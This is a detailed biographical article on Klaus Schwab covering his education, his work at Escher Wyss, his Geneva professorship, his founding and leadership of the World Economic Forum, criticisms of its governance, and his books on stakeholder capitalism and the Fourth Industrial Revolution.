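# Klaus Schwab: The Career of the World Economic Forum's Founder

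## Degrees, industrial work and the Geneva professorship

Klaus Schwab, born on 30 March 1938 in Ravensburg in southern Germany, is a German engineer and economist who founded the World Economic Forum in 1971 and led it for more than fifty years. The Forum, called the European Management Forum until 1987, is a non-profit foundation near Geneva that brings together leaders from business, government and other fields. It is best known for its annual January meeting in Davos, a Swiss mountain resort. The meeting draws around 3,000 participants, according to *Global Economy Prize Laureate 2018*, a short biography from the Kiel Institute, a German economic research institute that gave Schwab a prize.

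Most of what is known about Schwab's career before the Forum comes from Schwab or the Forum itself. The historian Hiepel (2023) notes that research on the European Management Forum's past can draw only on the official history, which rests on internal documents. The later, fifty-year edition of that history, the World Economic Forum's *A Partner in Shaping History*, gives a short account of his early career. *Gastgeber der Mächtigen* ("Host of the Powerful"; Dunsch, 2017), a biography by a journalist who covered Davos for the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*, is more detailed and a little more detached, but Dunsch too had Schwab's cooperation and several hours of his time. Some of the titles and dates can be checked against library records and a few outside reports, but not much else can.

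### Five degrees in five years

The CV on the World Economic Forum's *Our founder* page has five earned degrees:

| Year | Degree | University | What it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | Diplom-Ingenieur | ETH Zurich, the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology | Full first degree in mechanical engineering, roughly a master's today |
| 1963 | Licence in economic and social sciences | Fribourg, Switzerland | Full first degree in economics, also roughly a master's |
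| 1966 | Dr. sc. techn. | ETH Zurich | Research doctorate in technical sciences |
| 1967 | Dr. rer. pol. | Fribourg | Research doctorate in economics |
| 1967 | Master of Public Administration | Harvard, Kennedy School of Government | Professional degree in government |

The available sources support Schwab's academic titles. EconBiz's *Klaus Schwab*, an entry in a catalogue of economics literature that takes its personal data from the German National Library, lists both doctorates and the engineering diploma. For Harvard, Avi-Yonah and Tong wrote in a September 2017 student newspaper report, *Kennedy School Forum Spotlights Path Forward for Global Economy*, that Schwab had graduated from the school 50 years earlier, which gives 1967. Some accounts date the engineering diploma to 1961, but the Forum's CV and the Kiel Institute both give 1962.

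Schwab was able to earn five degrees in five years because his studies overlapped. Dunsch writes that he went to Fribourg after finishing in Zurich, but according to the World Economic Forum's history he studied engineering and economics at the same time from 1957. The dates favour the Forum's version, since he received his licence one year after his diploma, which left little time for a separate course. He then wrote both doctorates largely while working in Frankfurt, and spent a year at Harvard at the end of that period.

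Accounts of his marks also differ. According to the Forum's history, he earned every degree with the highest honours. The Forum's CV lists "summa cum laude" only for the Fribourg licence, while Dunsch applies the phrase to the two doctorates and adds drily that Schwab likes to mention it.

### An engineering doctorate about credit

For his diploma project at ETH, Dunsch writes, Schwab designed a turbine for Sécheron, a Geneva company, and between 1958 and 1962 he worked on the shop floor of several firms. His engineering doctorate, however, was on a question of finance. The thesis was titled *Der längerfristige Exportkredit als betriebswirtschaftliches Problem des Maschinenbaues*, or "Longer-term export credit as a business problem of machine building". ETH's library lists it under 1965, a year before the date of the degree.

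With export credit, a seller, or a bank backing the seller, gives a foreign customer time to pay. This matters a great deal to machine makers, because a large machine costs more than most buyers can pay at once and earns back its price only over years of use. The meaning of "longer-term" varied by country. Austria's export guarantee scheme used the same German word for deals of more than two years, according to the Austrian Institute of Economic Research (WIFO, 1960).

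Suppose a German firm sells a machine abroad for 1,000,000 marks that cost 900,000 to build. The buyer pays 200,000 on delivery and the remaining 800,000 in five yearly instalments of 160,000, plus 6 per cent interest on the outstanding balance, which comes to 144,000 marks in total. The firm has to pay its workers and its steel supplier now, so it borrows 800,000 from its bank and repays the loan as the buyer pays. If the bank charges 7 per cent, the firm pays 168,000 marks in interest. It loses 24,000 on the financing, about a quarter of the 100,000 profit it expected. If the buyer defaults after the second instalment, the firm is left 480,000 marks short, nearly five times the expected profit.

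A firm that sells a machine on credit can lose money on it even if the machine is excellent. The firm has to decide what interest rate to charge and how much to pay a bank or a government to take over the risk of default. Machine builders do face these problems, which may be why a technical university accepted a thesis on them, but solving them does not require knowing how to design a machine.

The subject of the thesis also matched Schwab's job. From 1963 to 1966 he was personal assistant to the managing director of the VDMA, the trade association of German machine builders, in Frankfurt. In 1966 he published *Der Exportkredit*, a guide for practitioners subtitled "Advice for the German Exporter", with the association as contributor (Schwab, 1966). The guide is so close to the thesis in subject and date that it is probably a practical application of it. The association later asked Schwab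 for a book on the management of engineering firms, which appeared in 1971.

Neither the Forum's CV nor Dunsch gives the title of Schwab's Fribourg doctorate. Schwab has recalled writing one of his theses on the right balance between private and public investment. His ETH doctorate was about how a firm gets paid and his ETH diploma project was a turbine, so the thesis he recalled was most likely the licence or the doctoral thesis at Fribourg. If so, the Fribourg work was economics in the ordinary sense, about how a country divides its spending.

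"Engineer-economist" therefore fits Schwab's diplomas but is a little inaccurate about his work. There is no sign that he designed anything after 1962. His posts and publications over the following decade all concern running or financing engineering companies, or teaching management. The German National Library's data, which EconBiz reproduces, lists him as a professor of *Betriebswirtschaft* (business administration), which German-speaking universities treat as a separate subject from *Volkswirtschaft*, the study of whole economies. It would be more exact to call him a management specialist with an engineer's training.

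### Harvard and Henry Kissinger

Schwab spent the academic year 1966–67 at Harvard, partly on his father's advice. He seems to have wanted to attend the Business School. Dunsch reports that the dean, George Pierce Baker, turned him down and that Schwab got into Harvard through the Littauer Center instead, the public administration school soon renamed after John F. Kennedy. A gap in the admission rules let him start in the second year of study. This would explain why Schwab, who was interested in management, earned a degree in public administration.

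At a Harvard event in March 2014, Schwab called his year of study there "a life changing experience" and said it led him to decide to go into public service for good, The Harvard Crimson reported. It may have influenced him in that way, but he next joined the board of a machinery company.

According to the World Economic Forum's history, Schwab "had met" Henry Kissinger and the economist John Kenneth Galbraith at Harvard, and both later became frequent guests at Davos. Dunsch likewise writes that Schwab got to know the two men and stayed in touch with them. The best-known claim about the Harvard year is that Kissinger, then a professor there and later US national security adviser and secretary of state, became Schwab's mentor. Neither account mentions a course with Kissinger, any supervision of Schwab's work, or help in getting a post. Kissinger may well have given Schwab advice during an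 acquaintance that began when Schwab was 28 and lasted for decades, and people use "mentor" loosely, but these accounts support only the acquaintance.

The word fits Baker better. The Forum's history describes a close friendship between him and Schwab, and Baker, who had rejected the application, chaired the first Davos meeting in 1971.

### Escher Wyss and the merger with Sulzer

On his return in 1967 Schwab, aged 29, went straight onto the managing board of Escher Wyss, a Zurich engineering company with about 10,000 employees. Dunsch does not find this very surprising, because Schwab's father Eugen ran the company's turbine factory in Ravensburg. The World Economic Forum's history calls the father managing director of "a Swiss machinery company" and, a few sentences later, puts the son on the board of Escher Wyss, without saying that the two companies were the same. It also somewhat overstates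 the father's position, since he headed one factory or, according to the Kiel Institute, a subsidiary. This does not prove that Eugen Schwab arranged the appointment, and his son had two doctorates, a Harvard degree and three years at the industry's main German association. But few men of 29 with that record would have started on the board of a firm this size, and the family connection is the obvious part of the explanation.

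Accounts of Schwab's work at Escher Wyss have become inflated over time. The World Economic Forum's short biography, *Klaus Schwab*, states that he "managed the restructuring of a leading Swiss machine building group". The Forum's longer history and Dunsch report more specifically that Escher Wyss was becoming part of Sulzer, a machinery group from Winterthur, and that Schwab was the board member responsible for the integration. Such work involves deciding which products, plants and managers to keep.

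An essay in the journal of the Haus der Kulturen der Welt, a cultural centre in Berlin, attributes the merger to foreign competition, which had got Escher Wyss into trouble during the 1960s, when governments no longer rescued industrial firms. The company's late nineteenth-century shipbuilding halls had become obsolete, and one of them later became a theatre, the Schiffbau in Zurich. Neither Dunsch nor the Forum's history gives the number of jobs or plants that the integration eliminated, so one cannot judge from them how well Schwab managed it.

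The essay also says that Schwab helped negotiate the merger. The Forum claims a smaller role for him, and its accounts do not usually understate his part, so there is reason to doubt this. The Forum's CV gives his employer as "Sulzer Escher Wyss AG" for the whole period from 1967. The combined name may have been applied later, but it is consistent with the two companies having largely settled the deal before Schwab arrived. By 1970 the merger was practically complete, and he left after about three years in industrial management, all spent on this task.

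### The part-time chair in Geneva

In 1969, while still working in industry, Schwab became a part-time professor at the Centre d'Études Industrielles (CEI), a management institute in Geneva. The aluminium company Alcan had founded the institute, which later merged into IMD, the business school in Lausanne. Dunsch writes that many of Schwab's students were older than he was.

The University of Geneva offered Schwab the professorship in autumn 1972. The first Davos meeting had taken place more than a year and a half earlier, the second had drawn far fewer people, and the young foundation was relying on bank loans to keep going. Dunsch describes the university post as a second leg for Schwab to stand on. Schwab also decided against a career in industry, turning down management positions that year at Mannesmann and Gutehoffnungshütte, two large German industrial companies.

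The post was a part-time professorship of business policy, then the usual name for what business schools now mostly call strategy. The subject covered how the people at the top of a company set its direction, as distinct from accounting, production or marketing, and it was a natural one for someone who had just spent three years on a merger. According to the World Economic Forum's history, Schwab took on two-thirds of a professor's full teaching load, while according to Dunsch's book the job was supposed to take two-thirds of his working time. The Forum's version is easier to believe, since he was also building up an organisation. By the Forum's own account, much of his energy went into the Forum throughout those years.

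Schwab held the professorship for about three decades. It ended in 2002 according to the Lucerne Festival, on whose board he has sat, and Georgetown University's Berkley Center, or in 2003 according to the Forum's CV and Dunsch. The "Professor" that the Forum puts before his name comes from a real university chair, though he never held it full-time.

Since then Schwab has been an honorary professor at Geneva, a title that recognises past service and is not a teaching post. He also has honorary professorships at universities where he did not hold a regular chair, including Peking University and Ben-Gurion University in Israel. His World Economic Forum CV lists 18 honorary doctorates, from Bishop's University in Quebec in 1991 to the University of Cambodia in 2022. He received all of them while he led the Forum.

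## Founding and leading the World Economic Forum, 1971 to 2024

When Schwab left Escher Wyss in 1970, he set up a three-person office in Geneva to prepare a conference. He was teaching at a business school at the time. The usual account, in which a young professor had an idea, risked his own money on it and invited Europe's business leaders to Davos, is roughly right about the money but leaves out the school.

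### The first symposium

That school, the Centre d'Études Industrielles, was about to turn 25. In *How Powerful are Transnational Elite Clubs*, the political scientist Graz (2003) used archives and interviews to reconstruct how the anniversary was planned. The school put Schwab, a junior teacher, in charge, and he proposed a large conference instead of the usual dinner. He had contacts in Davos through his father. Most of the speakers had already lectured on the school's programmes, and Graz thinks the big American names would not have come without the school's reputation.

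Schwab ran the conference through a private company, International Education Services, rather than as the school's employee. He and an associate, the lawyer Duri Capaul, set up the company in May 1970. In June Capaul sent the school's director a letter of terms under which the company would own all rights to the symposium and could freely use the school's name and know-how, and the school would leave every decision to Schwab. The director signed, though Graz is unsure whether he understood what he was giving away. The agreement left Schwab free to carry on without the school.

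Hiepel, who cites this research, thinks it hardly diminishes Schwab's role. That seems fair, since Schwab did the organising and, by the Forum's account, carried the financial risk, using his savings and some help from his parents. But he also had a respected school's name and contacts to draw on from the start.

Schwab's subject was also topical. Jean-Jacques Servan-Schreiber's 1967 French bestseller *Le défi américain* ("The American Challenge") had warned that European firms were falling behind American ones in technology and management, and Schwab offered to help close the gap. According to Hiepel, the president of the European Commission promised support if the organisation was independent and non-profit and met in a member state. Davos was not in a member state, but two commissioners came anyway. The requirement to be independent and non-profit may be one reason Schwab later made the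 organisation a foundation.

The European Management Symposium ran from 24 January to 7 February 1971, with 444 participants from 31 countries. Most came from western European businesses, according to the swissinfo journalist Allen. The World Economic Forum's history rounds the figure to 450 and adds 50 lecturers and journalists. Other accounts include the lecturers and journalists in the 444. The first week was about the future and the second about corporate strategy. Managers tried out decisions on computer models, and the results appeared on large screens.

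Revenue was about 2 million Swiss francs, or roughly 4,500 francs per participant. The profit was 25,000 francs, a little over 1 per cent of revenue, and there would have been none with six fewer participants paying that average.

Schwab put the 25,000 francs into a new foundation, the European Management Forum. Its deed is dated 29 January, more than a week before the symposium ended, so he must have decided on the foundation before he knew the final accounts. A Swiss foundation has no owners. A board manages its assets for a stated purpose, and a public authority, in this case the federal Department of the Interior, supervises the board. The supervisory decree records the purpose as promoting events at which industry, especially European industry, could work out ideas for "responsible and successful management", with no mention of diplomacy.

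### From management seminar to political meeting

The second symposium, in 1972, nearly ended the project. Fewer than 300 people came, about a third fewer than at the first. Hermann Josef Abs, the chairman of Deutsche Bank, was to preside but cancelled at short notice, so Schwab had to chair it himself, the only time he did so. The Forum's history titles its chapter on that year "The Triumph of an Idea", after a newspaper headline.

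Attendance recovered to 450 in 1973, then jumped to 780 in 1974 and 860 in 1975. In between, the system of fixed exchange rates had collapsed, and the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973 had set off an oil crisis. Attendance grew even though companies were cutting their training budgets in the recession. In the foundation's report for the period, Schwab attributed the growth to a greater demand in a crisis for help in understanding political and economic developments. This is plausible, because firms could learn American management methods at any good business school, but by 1974 they also needed to know what governments would do about oil and currencies.

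Politicians became a regular part of the Davos programme around 1974. China Daily (2013) dates the first invitations to political leaders to January of that year, but Luxembourg's prime minister, Pierre Werner, had already presented his plan for a European monetary union at Davos in 1972. The Forum held two roundtables with governments in 1973 and seven in 1974. In 1976 it brought more than 1,500 people to Montreux for a meeting between Arab and European businesses, and 26 developing countries used that year's Davos programme to present investment projects. Ministers came to Davos to find investors, and their presence gave executives a reason to attend.

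In 1982 Schwab added a closed session, the Informal Gathering of World Economic Leaders, where politicians and business leaders could talk off the record. By 1987 it had grown to more than 50 heads of government, ministers and chiefs of international organisations.

The European Management Forum became the World Economic Forum that year. According to its history, the new name reflected a worldwide membership and the importance of economic policy in its work. By 1989 more than half the members came from outside Europe, which supports the claim about membership. Hiepel adds that the original worry of 1971, that Europe would decline against the United States, had faded because the decline had not happened. *The rise and fall of private advocacy forums*, by the historians Ballor and Pitteloud (2025), connects the change to a wider trend of chief executives organising as a political force.

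According to Graz, the foundation's board consisted of four low-profile associates of Schwab until 1987, and companies paid mainly to hear management experts. Afterwards chief executives of multinationals such as Nestlé, Coca-Cola and BP joined the board, and companies paid for access to the network. This change probably mattered more than the new name. Henri Schwamm, a former vice-president of the board, told Graz that Davos had given up its intellectual roots for "the thinking of the big names".

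### Schwab's offices and the Forum's income

News reports often call Schwab simply the "head" of the Forum, which blurs several positions:

| Position | What it involved | Who held it |
|---|---|---|
| Founder | A fact about 1971, not a post | Schwab |
| Chair of the Board of Trustees | Leading the highest governing body | Schwab, until April 2025 |
| Executive chairman | Chairing the Forum and also directing its management | Schwab, until the change announced in May 2024 |
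| President | Leading the managing board, which runs daily business | Børge Brende, from 2017 to February 2026 |

Older texts can be confusing because writers in 1990 and 2003 still called Schwab the Forum's president. Later, a separate president ran the organisation from day to day, while Schwab directed the management as executive chairman.

The board had the legal power to replace Schwab, but it is hard to imagine the four close associates who served on it before 1987 doing so. Later trustees were far more powerful, and by 2024 there were 29, including the heads of the International Monetary Fund and the European Central Bank. But they had demanding jobs elsewhere, and several led companies that were the Forum's customers. Schwab also led both the staff and the board that was supposed to oversee them. Supervision was therefore weak, even if everyone acted in good faith.

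The Forum's money comes mostly from companies, which pay yearly membership or partnership fees and charges for attending meetings. China Daily reports that the Forum introduced membership in 1976 for "the 1,000 leading companies of the world". That number was a goal at first, and in July 1977 only 71 companies held the special status for regular participants. In 2011 ordinary membership cost $52,000 a year and the top level, "Strategic Partner", cost $527,000. Entry to the annual meeting cost another $19,000 per person, so a Strategic Partner that sent five people paid $622,000 before hotels and flights.

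Graz found that the Forum's total income rose from 30 million francs in 1994–95 to 63 million in 2000–01, when meeting fees supplied less than 40 per cent of it. About half of the participants at Davos attended free as guests of the Forum. Companies' payments covered the guests' costs, so the companies were in effect paying to meet them.

### The Greek and Turkish prime ministers

Schwab's reputation as a peacemaker rests mainly on bringing together the leaders of Greece and Turkey, two NATO allies in dispute over Cyprus and the Aegean seabed. According to the World Economic Forum's history, he spent January 1986 shuttling between Athens and Ankara to bring Andreas Papandreou and Turgut Özal to Davos. The two prime ministers shook hands before the cameras and sat on the same economic panel. The *Financial Times* wrote at the time that the meeting took place "thanks to Klaus Schwab", in an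 article the Forum has since reprinted.

According to *Failed Dialogue* (Khachatryan and Hambaryan, 2025), the two leaders had also agreed to open a dialogue with a private breakfast on 2 February, but Papandreou called it off after a Turkish newspaper leaked the plan. The Forum's history leaves this out. The leaders shook hands but did not have the breakfast, which may be why Bilge (2015), in *The "Spirit Of Davos" Revisited*, counts the 1988 meeting as the first between the two countries' leaders since 1978.

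In March 1987 a quarrel over oil exploration in the Aegean brought Greece and Turkey close to war. Khachatryan and Hambaryan credit the United States and Britain with calming it. In the Forum's more flattering account, Özal later told Schwab that war would have been unavoidable if he had not met Papandreou in Davos the year before. Özal may well have said this, and meeting an opponent can make him easier to trust. But the evidence is a private remark to Schwab, reported by Schwab's own organisation, and a handshake and a panel are a weak basis for trust.

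After the crisis both men had strong reasons to talk. Bilge notes that Turkey applied to join the European Community in April 1987 and that Greece could veto the application. Papandreou announced that month that he was ready for a dialogue, and the two leaders exchanged secret letters. They met in Davos on 30 and 31 January 1988. The Forum's history again credits Schwab with many preparatory visits. TIME's February 1988 report *Trying to Melt The Ice* describes the meetings as "secretly arranged", which is consistent with a go-between, though the leaders had also been writing to each other directly.

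They agreed to open a direct telephone line, meet at least once a year and set up working parties on political and economic affairs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Greece, Turkey in Accord*. The result, which the Forum calls the "Davos Declaration", was a joint press communiqué that did not settle the disputes over either Cyprus or the Aegean. The two men met again in Brussels in March and in Athens in June, but the process was over by the end of 1989. Bilge blames the European Community for giving Turkey too little encouragement, and sees the episode as a forerunner of a later, more durable rapprochement. Khachatryan and Hambaryan judge it a missed opportunity. The Forum claims in its history that historians regard the declaration as "the beginning of a new era", which is too strong.

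Without Schwab, the 1986 handshake would probably not have happened that winter. The 1988 talks would probably have taken place somewhere anyway, since both governments wanted them and their leaders met in Brussels about five weeks later. Davos gave the two prime ministers cover, because each could say he was attending an economic conference and neither had to visit the other's capital first.

### Mandela and de Klerk

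South Africa is weaker evidence of Schwab as a peacemaker, because the main negotiation had already begun. At the 1992 annual meeting, Nelson Mandela, then leader of the African National Congress (ANC), appeared with President F. W. de Klerk and the Zulu leader Mangosuthu Buthelezi. It was their first joint appearance outside South Africa, and Schwab had travelled to the country several times to negotiate the terms.

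In 1990 Schwab invited the leaders of South Africa's political groups to the Forum's offices in Geneva. Frédéric Sicre, a former managing director of the Forum, has described this as the first inclusive meeting between the country's parties and its business leaders. According to Sicre, much of the discussion was about whether creating wealth or redistributing it should come first.

De Klerk had released Mandela in February 1990, and their sides had held formal talks since that May. Multi-party negotiations on a new constitution opened near Johannesburg in December 1991, about six weeks before Davos. None of this depended on Schwab, and there is little reason to think apartheid would have ended later or differently without the joint appearance. The appearance did put Buthelezi, who had personally stayed away from the December opening, on a stage with the other two.

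Davos more plausibly influenced South African economic policy. In 1990 the ANC still wanted to nationalise the mines and banks, and Mandela later said his time at the Forum had helped convince him of the benefits of a market economy. But the visit may only have hastened the change, since the Soviet Union had just collapsed and any new South African government was going to need foreign investment.

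### Affiliated bodies and Swiss recognition

From the late 1990s Schwab built a group of organisations around the annual meeting. In 1998 he and his wife Hilde founded the Schwab Foundation for Social Entrepreneurship, which supports people who use business methods for social ends. She has led it since then. In 2004 the Young Global Leaders programme replaced an earlier scheme that chose about 100 people under 40 each year and invited them to Davos for five years. In 2011 Schwab created the Global Shapers, a network for still younger people with local groups in more than 500 cities, according to the World Economic Forum's *History* page. Through these programmes the Forum gets to know promising people well before they become ministers or chief executives.

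In January 2015 Switzerland recognised the Forum as an "other international body" under its Host State Act, which covers international organisations based in the country. In his foreword to the Forum's history, Schwab describes this as recognition as "the international Organisation for Public Private Cooperation", which sounds grander than the legal category. The Forum is still a private foundation and has no member states, unlike the United Nations.

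### Pay, contracts and influence

The main criticisms of Schwab's leadership in these decades are separate from the misconduct allegations of 2024 and 2025, which he denies. One concerns his pay of about 1 million francs a year, which the Swiss broadcaster SRF contrasted with the Forum's exemption from federal tax and the public money that supports its annual meeting. In 2003, for example, Swiss taxpayers covered almost all of a security bill of about 15 million francs, according to Graz. Schwab had also called excessive executive salaries "no longer socially acceptable". In his defence, he was running a large international organisation, and the largest Swiss companies pay their chief executives far more. But those companies do not claim to be charities, so whether his pay was excessive depends on whether one compares the Forum with a company or a charity.

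Schwab's biographer Dunsch has criticised the Forum's financial reports for not breaking down income or spending. The Forum did publish annual reports, from which Graz took its total income and the share that came from meeting fees. The Forum also had to submit its accounts to the federal supervisor, but this does not help readers find out what a particular programme costs, and an organisation that asks for public support could easily publish more.

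The USWeb affair is more serious. In 1998 the Forum gave USWeb, an American internet company, a contract worth several million dollars. Shortly afterwards, according to press reports, Schwab joined the company's board and received valuable stock options. This was a plain conflict of interest, even though the order of events does not prove that the seat was a reward for the contract, and a technology company had other reasons to want the host of Davos on its board. When the head of a non-profit accepts something valuable from a supplier, outsiders cannot tell whose interests the contract served. The usual remedies are to decline the benefit or hand it to the organisation.

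In January 2000 the *Wall Street Journal* and the *Washington Post* published investigations into the Forum's links with profit-making businesses. The private company behind the first symposium still existed under another name, and Schwab and his wife also had roles in it. Graz found in the commercial register that they had given up these roles by February 2001.

The broadest criticism is that the Forum gives large companies unaccountable influence. *Le Monde diplomatique*, a French monthly, called Davos the meeting place of the "masters of the world", while the investor George Soros, a regular guest, called it a big cocktail party. Graz observes that people close to the Forum tend to deny its power and its opponents tend to exaggerate it.

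Davos is no longer only for business. Scientists, activists, artists, politicians and other non-executives make up about half of those who go, according to a list of misconceptions about the meeting published by the Carnegie Endowment (2011), an American foreign-policy think tank. But the companies pay and the Forum chooses the guests. In 2001 about 30 leaders of campaigning groups attended, roughly 1 per cent of participants. Graz reports that Greenpeace turned down the next invitation when it learned that it could not attend the meetings of a task force to which it officially belonged.

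The Forum's other reply is that it takes no positions and only provides a place to talk. Hiepel partly agrees, finding the range of views at Davos too wide for an ordinary lobby group. Hiepel also reports the complaint that the Forum's closed gatherings lack transparency and democratic legitimacy, and says their results are very hard to trace. The idea for the North American Free Trade Agreement supposedly came out of one such gathering, but the source for this is the Forum's own history. When Graz sent a questionnaire to 715 business participants, the Forum's director general told him to stop contacting its members.

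Graz, like Ballor and Pitteloud, doubts that the Forum ever governed anything. It cannot pass laws, so an idea from Davos has no effect unless a government adopts it. Ballor and Pitteloud argue that such forums had influence only while elected politicians found them useful, that this influence has faded since the 1990s, and that the forums' staff have good reason to overstate it. Even if they are right, ministers' time is scarce, and a firm that pays the Forum half a million dollars a year has a better chance of a private hour with a minister than a trade union or a small manufacturer does. The conversations are off the record, so outsiders cannot check what came of them.

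## Books and ideas, from stakeholders to artificial intelligence

Schwab published most of his books after the age of 75, when the Forum was already famous. He has given the current era a new name every few years, but his advice has changed much less and goes back to a view of companies he put forward in 1971.

### Stakeholders and shareholders

Schwab first set out the stakeholder concept in *Moderne Unternehmensführung im Maschinenbau* ("Modern Business Management in Mechanical Engineering"), the book the machine builders' association had asked him to write. The Forum dates it to 1970, but the author biography published with *Thriving and Leading in the Intelligent Age*, one of his recent books, gives 1971. According to that biography, he argued that a company must serve all its stakeholders, not only its shareholders, to prosper in the long term. A stakeholder is anyone who stands to gain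 or lose from what the company does, such as a customer, an employee or the town around a factory.

The economist Milton Friedman put the opposite case in the *New York Times Magazine* in September 1970. He argued that managers work for the shareholders and should make as much money for them as they can within the law and without deception. In his view, a manager who spends the company's money on a social cause is in effect taxing the shareholders without having been elected. Friedman thought workers and towns mattered, but he expected contracts, competition and laws to protect them.

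Schwab now presents the Forum as a reply to Friedman. "That's the reason I created the World Economic Forum," he said in a lecture in Johannesburg in May 2026. *'The intelligent age is replacing our cognitive capabilities with AI'* (2026), from The Sociable, a technology news site hostile to Schwab, quotes the lecture at length. The dates do not fit this account well, since Schwab was already preparing the first symposium, on American management methods, four months before Friedman's article appeared. The article could still have influenced the foundation's deed, which mentions "responsible" management. The idea that managers owe duties to people besides shareholders was not new, since American legal scholars had debated it in the 1930s. Schwab's contribution was to present it to a gathering of chief executives and to keep doing so for fifty years.

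In 1973 the participants at Davos adopted the Davos Manifesto, a code of conduct based on the stakeholder concept. The World Economic Forum's *Toward Common Metrics and Consistent Reporting of Sustainable Value Creation* quotes an English version in which the purpose of management is "to serve clients, shareholders, workers and employees, as well as societies". In the full text, which the Enterprise Engagement Alliance, an American business group, reprints, managers should give customers the best value, earn shareholders more than government bonds would pay, keep employees in work and raise their real wages, and act as trustees for future generations. The last clause adds that none of this is possible without enough profit.

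In the English version, managers are to "harmonize" these interests, while in the German version they are to balance conflicting interests. The German wording is franker, because some decisions benefit one group only at another's expense.

Suppose an engineering firm has a plant with 400 workers and 50 million francs of capital. The plant earns 3 million francs a year, a return of 6 per cent, while government bonds pay 4 per cent. If the firm moved the work abroad, the same capital would earn 5 million. On Friedman's view, the manager should close the plant after honouring every contract and legal duty. Under the manifesto, the shareholders already have their return above government bonds, and the clauses on employees and society favour staying. But customers might get cheaper machines from the new plant, and staying would cost the shareholders 2 million francs a year, or 5,000 francs for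 each job. The manifesto contains no weights for these interests, so a manager could cite it for either decision, even if each job cost 50,000 francs. The clause on profit would settle the matter only if the plant's losses threatened the whole firm.

Critics' main objection to the concept rests on this gap. The economist Michael Jensen argued in 2001 that a manager with several goals and no rule for trading them off has no goal, and that nobody can hold such a manager to account. The manager can defend poor returns to shareholders as good for employees, and layoffs as good for shareholders. The stakeholder concept could therefore increase managers' power in practice, though it appears to limit it.

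Schwab replies that companies' conduct can be measured. In 2020 the Forum and the four largest accounting firms published a common set of 21 core metrics, including emissions, pay gaps, injuries and taxes paid. This is a partial answer. Comparable figures make it harder for a company to boast about its conduct without evidence. They would show how many jobs the firm in the example had cut, but not whether it should have cut them, and they give the 400 workers no say. German law gives one group of stakeholders, employees, more power by letting them elect half the supervisory board in companies with more than 2,000 workers.

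Schwab has since admitted some of the weaknesses. In an interview with the podcast *Der Große Neustart*, published in January 2026 and transcribed by StationLM, he said that some companies had misused such criteria by making big announcements and not following through. He still expects the concept to prevail, because young people will refuse to work for irresponsible companies and customers will refuse to buy from them. If he is right, the disagreement with Friedman mostly disappears, since a manager who cared only about long-run profit would also treat people well. The concept matters only when treating people well costs shareholders money they never recover, and Schwab has said least about those cases.

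Stakeholder capitalism did become respectable. In 2019 the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large American companies, dropped its statement that companies exist mainly for their shareholders. The World Economic Forum (2019) cited this as proof that the idea had entered the mainstream. Schwab wrote a new manifesto, *Davos Manifesto 2020*, for the Forum's fiftieth anniversary. In it, he tells companies to harmonise "divergent interests" through a shared commitment to the company's long-term prosperity. But a town that loses its plant has no part in that prosperity, so the commitment still does not resolve the conflict between the town's interests and the company's.

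*Stakeholder Capitalism* (2021), written with Peter Vanham, extends the concept from the company to the whole economy. Schwab contrasts it with the shareholder capitalism of many Western companies and the state capitalism of China, and argues that governments, civil society and international bodies share responsibility with business for people and the planet. This makes the idea more attractive but harder to test, because no one is in a position to balance the interests of the world in the way a company's board can vote on a plant closure.

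The Forum had been measuring countries for much longer than companies, starting in 1979 with a yearly study of European competitiveness that grew into the *Global Competitiveness Report*. The report ranked economies by the conditions that make them productive, such as roads, schools and reliable courts, using official statistics and a survey of executives. The survey captured things that statistics miss, but it also made a country's score depend partly on executives' opinions of it. The last edition with a full ranking, in 2019, covered 141 economies. In 2025 anonymous whistleblowers alleged that Schwab had manipulated the rankings. He denies this, and the Forum's investigation found no material wrongdoing by him.

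### The Fourth Industrial Revolution

Schwab's best-known book, *The Fourth Industrial Revolution*, began as an article of the same name in the American journal *Foreign Affairs* in December 2015. The book came out on 15 January 2016, according to the World Economic Forum's *Shaping the Fourth Industrial Revolution to Benefit All* (2016), days before the Forum's annual meeting on the same theme. *Revolution Evolution* (2016), a review in the International Monetary Fund's magazine *Finance & Development*, called the book "admirably short and graceful" and also a "breathless tour".

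In Schwab's scheme, the first industrial revolution replaced muscle with steam and machines, the second brought electricity and mass production, and the third brought computers and the internet. The fourth combines digital, physical and biological technologies, as when software designs a protein or a factory's machines adjust themselves to one another. Schwab considers it a new revolution because it is moving faster than the earlier ones, affects nearly every industry in every country, and changes whole systems, such as how a country produces goods or governs itself, whereas earlier inventions often changed one product at a time.

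In one example, the book compares Detroit in 1990 with Silicon Valley in 2014. The three largest companies in each place had combined revenue of about $250 billion, but Detroit's employed 1.2 million people and Silicon Valley's 137,000. Because the example compares car makers with technology companies, which never needed as many factory workers, it is weaker evidence of a change within industries.

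Schwab's idea of a "fourth industrial revolution" had a precedent in "Industrie 4.0", a plan for factories in which networked machines coordinate production. A group advising the German government presented it at the Hannover trade fair in 2011. Schwab mentions the plan in his book and says that his own subject is much wider, which is fair, since Industrie 4.0 was about manufacturing and he added biology, government and personal identity. But in the World Economic Forum's *The Intelligent Age* (2024) he writes that he "coined the term" in 2016, which is wrong, because his own article had used it the month before the book. Other writers had used the English phrase as early as the 1940s, though Schwab made it famous.

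The writer Jeremy Rifkin objected in January 2016 that there was no fourth revolution. He argued that digital technology turns information of every kind into code, so one would expect it to spread into machines and biology, and to do so faster and more widely as it matures. On this view, speed and breadth are signs that the third revolution is succeeding, not that another has begun. Rifkin had an interest in the matter, having published *The Third Industrial Revolution* in 2011. But the objection is a good one, because each of the first three revolutions in Schwab's scheme has a new basic technology, and in 2016 Schwab could offer only a combination of existing ones for the fourth.

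The World Economic Forum's *Fourth Industrial Revolution Book Calls for Urgent Upgrade* (2018) announced the January 2018 sequel as *Shaping the Fourth Industrial Revolution*. The commercial edition, with Nicholas Davis as co-author, is titled *Shaping the Future of the Fourth Industrial Revolution*. The book mainly argues that leaders should build values and rules into technologies while they are still developing, instead of waiting until they cause damage.

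Artificial intelligence had a modest place in the 2016 book. The table of contents, as given in a library record for the World Economic Forum (2016) edition, lists two entries on it in a long appendix, one on decision-making and one on white-collar jobs. Other entries cover driverless cars, smart cities and the connected home. The book also reports a Forum survey of about 800 executives and experts. Three quarters expected AI to perform 30 per cent of corporate audits by 2025, and 45 per cent expected a machine on a company's board of directors by then.

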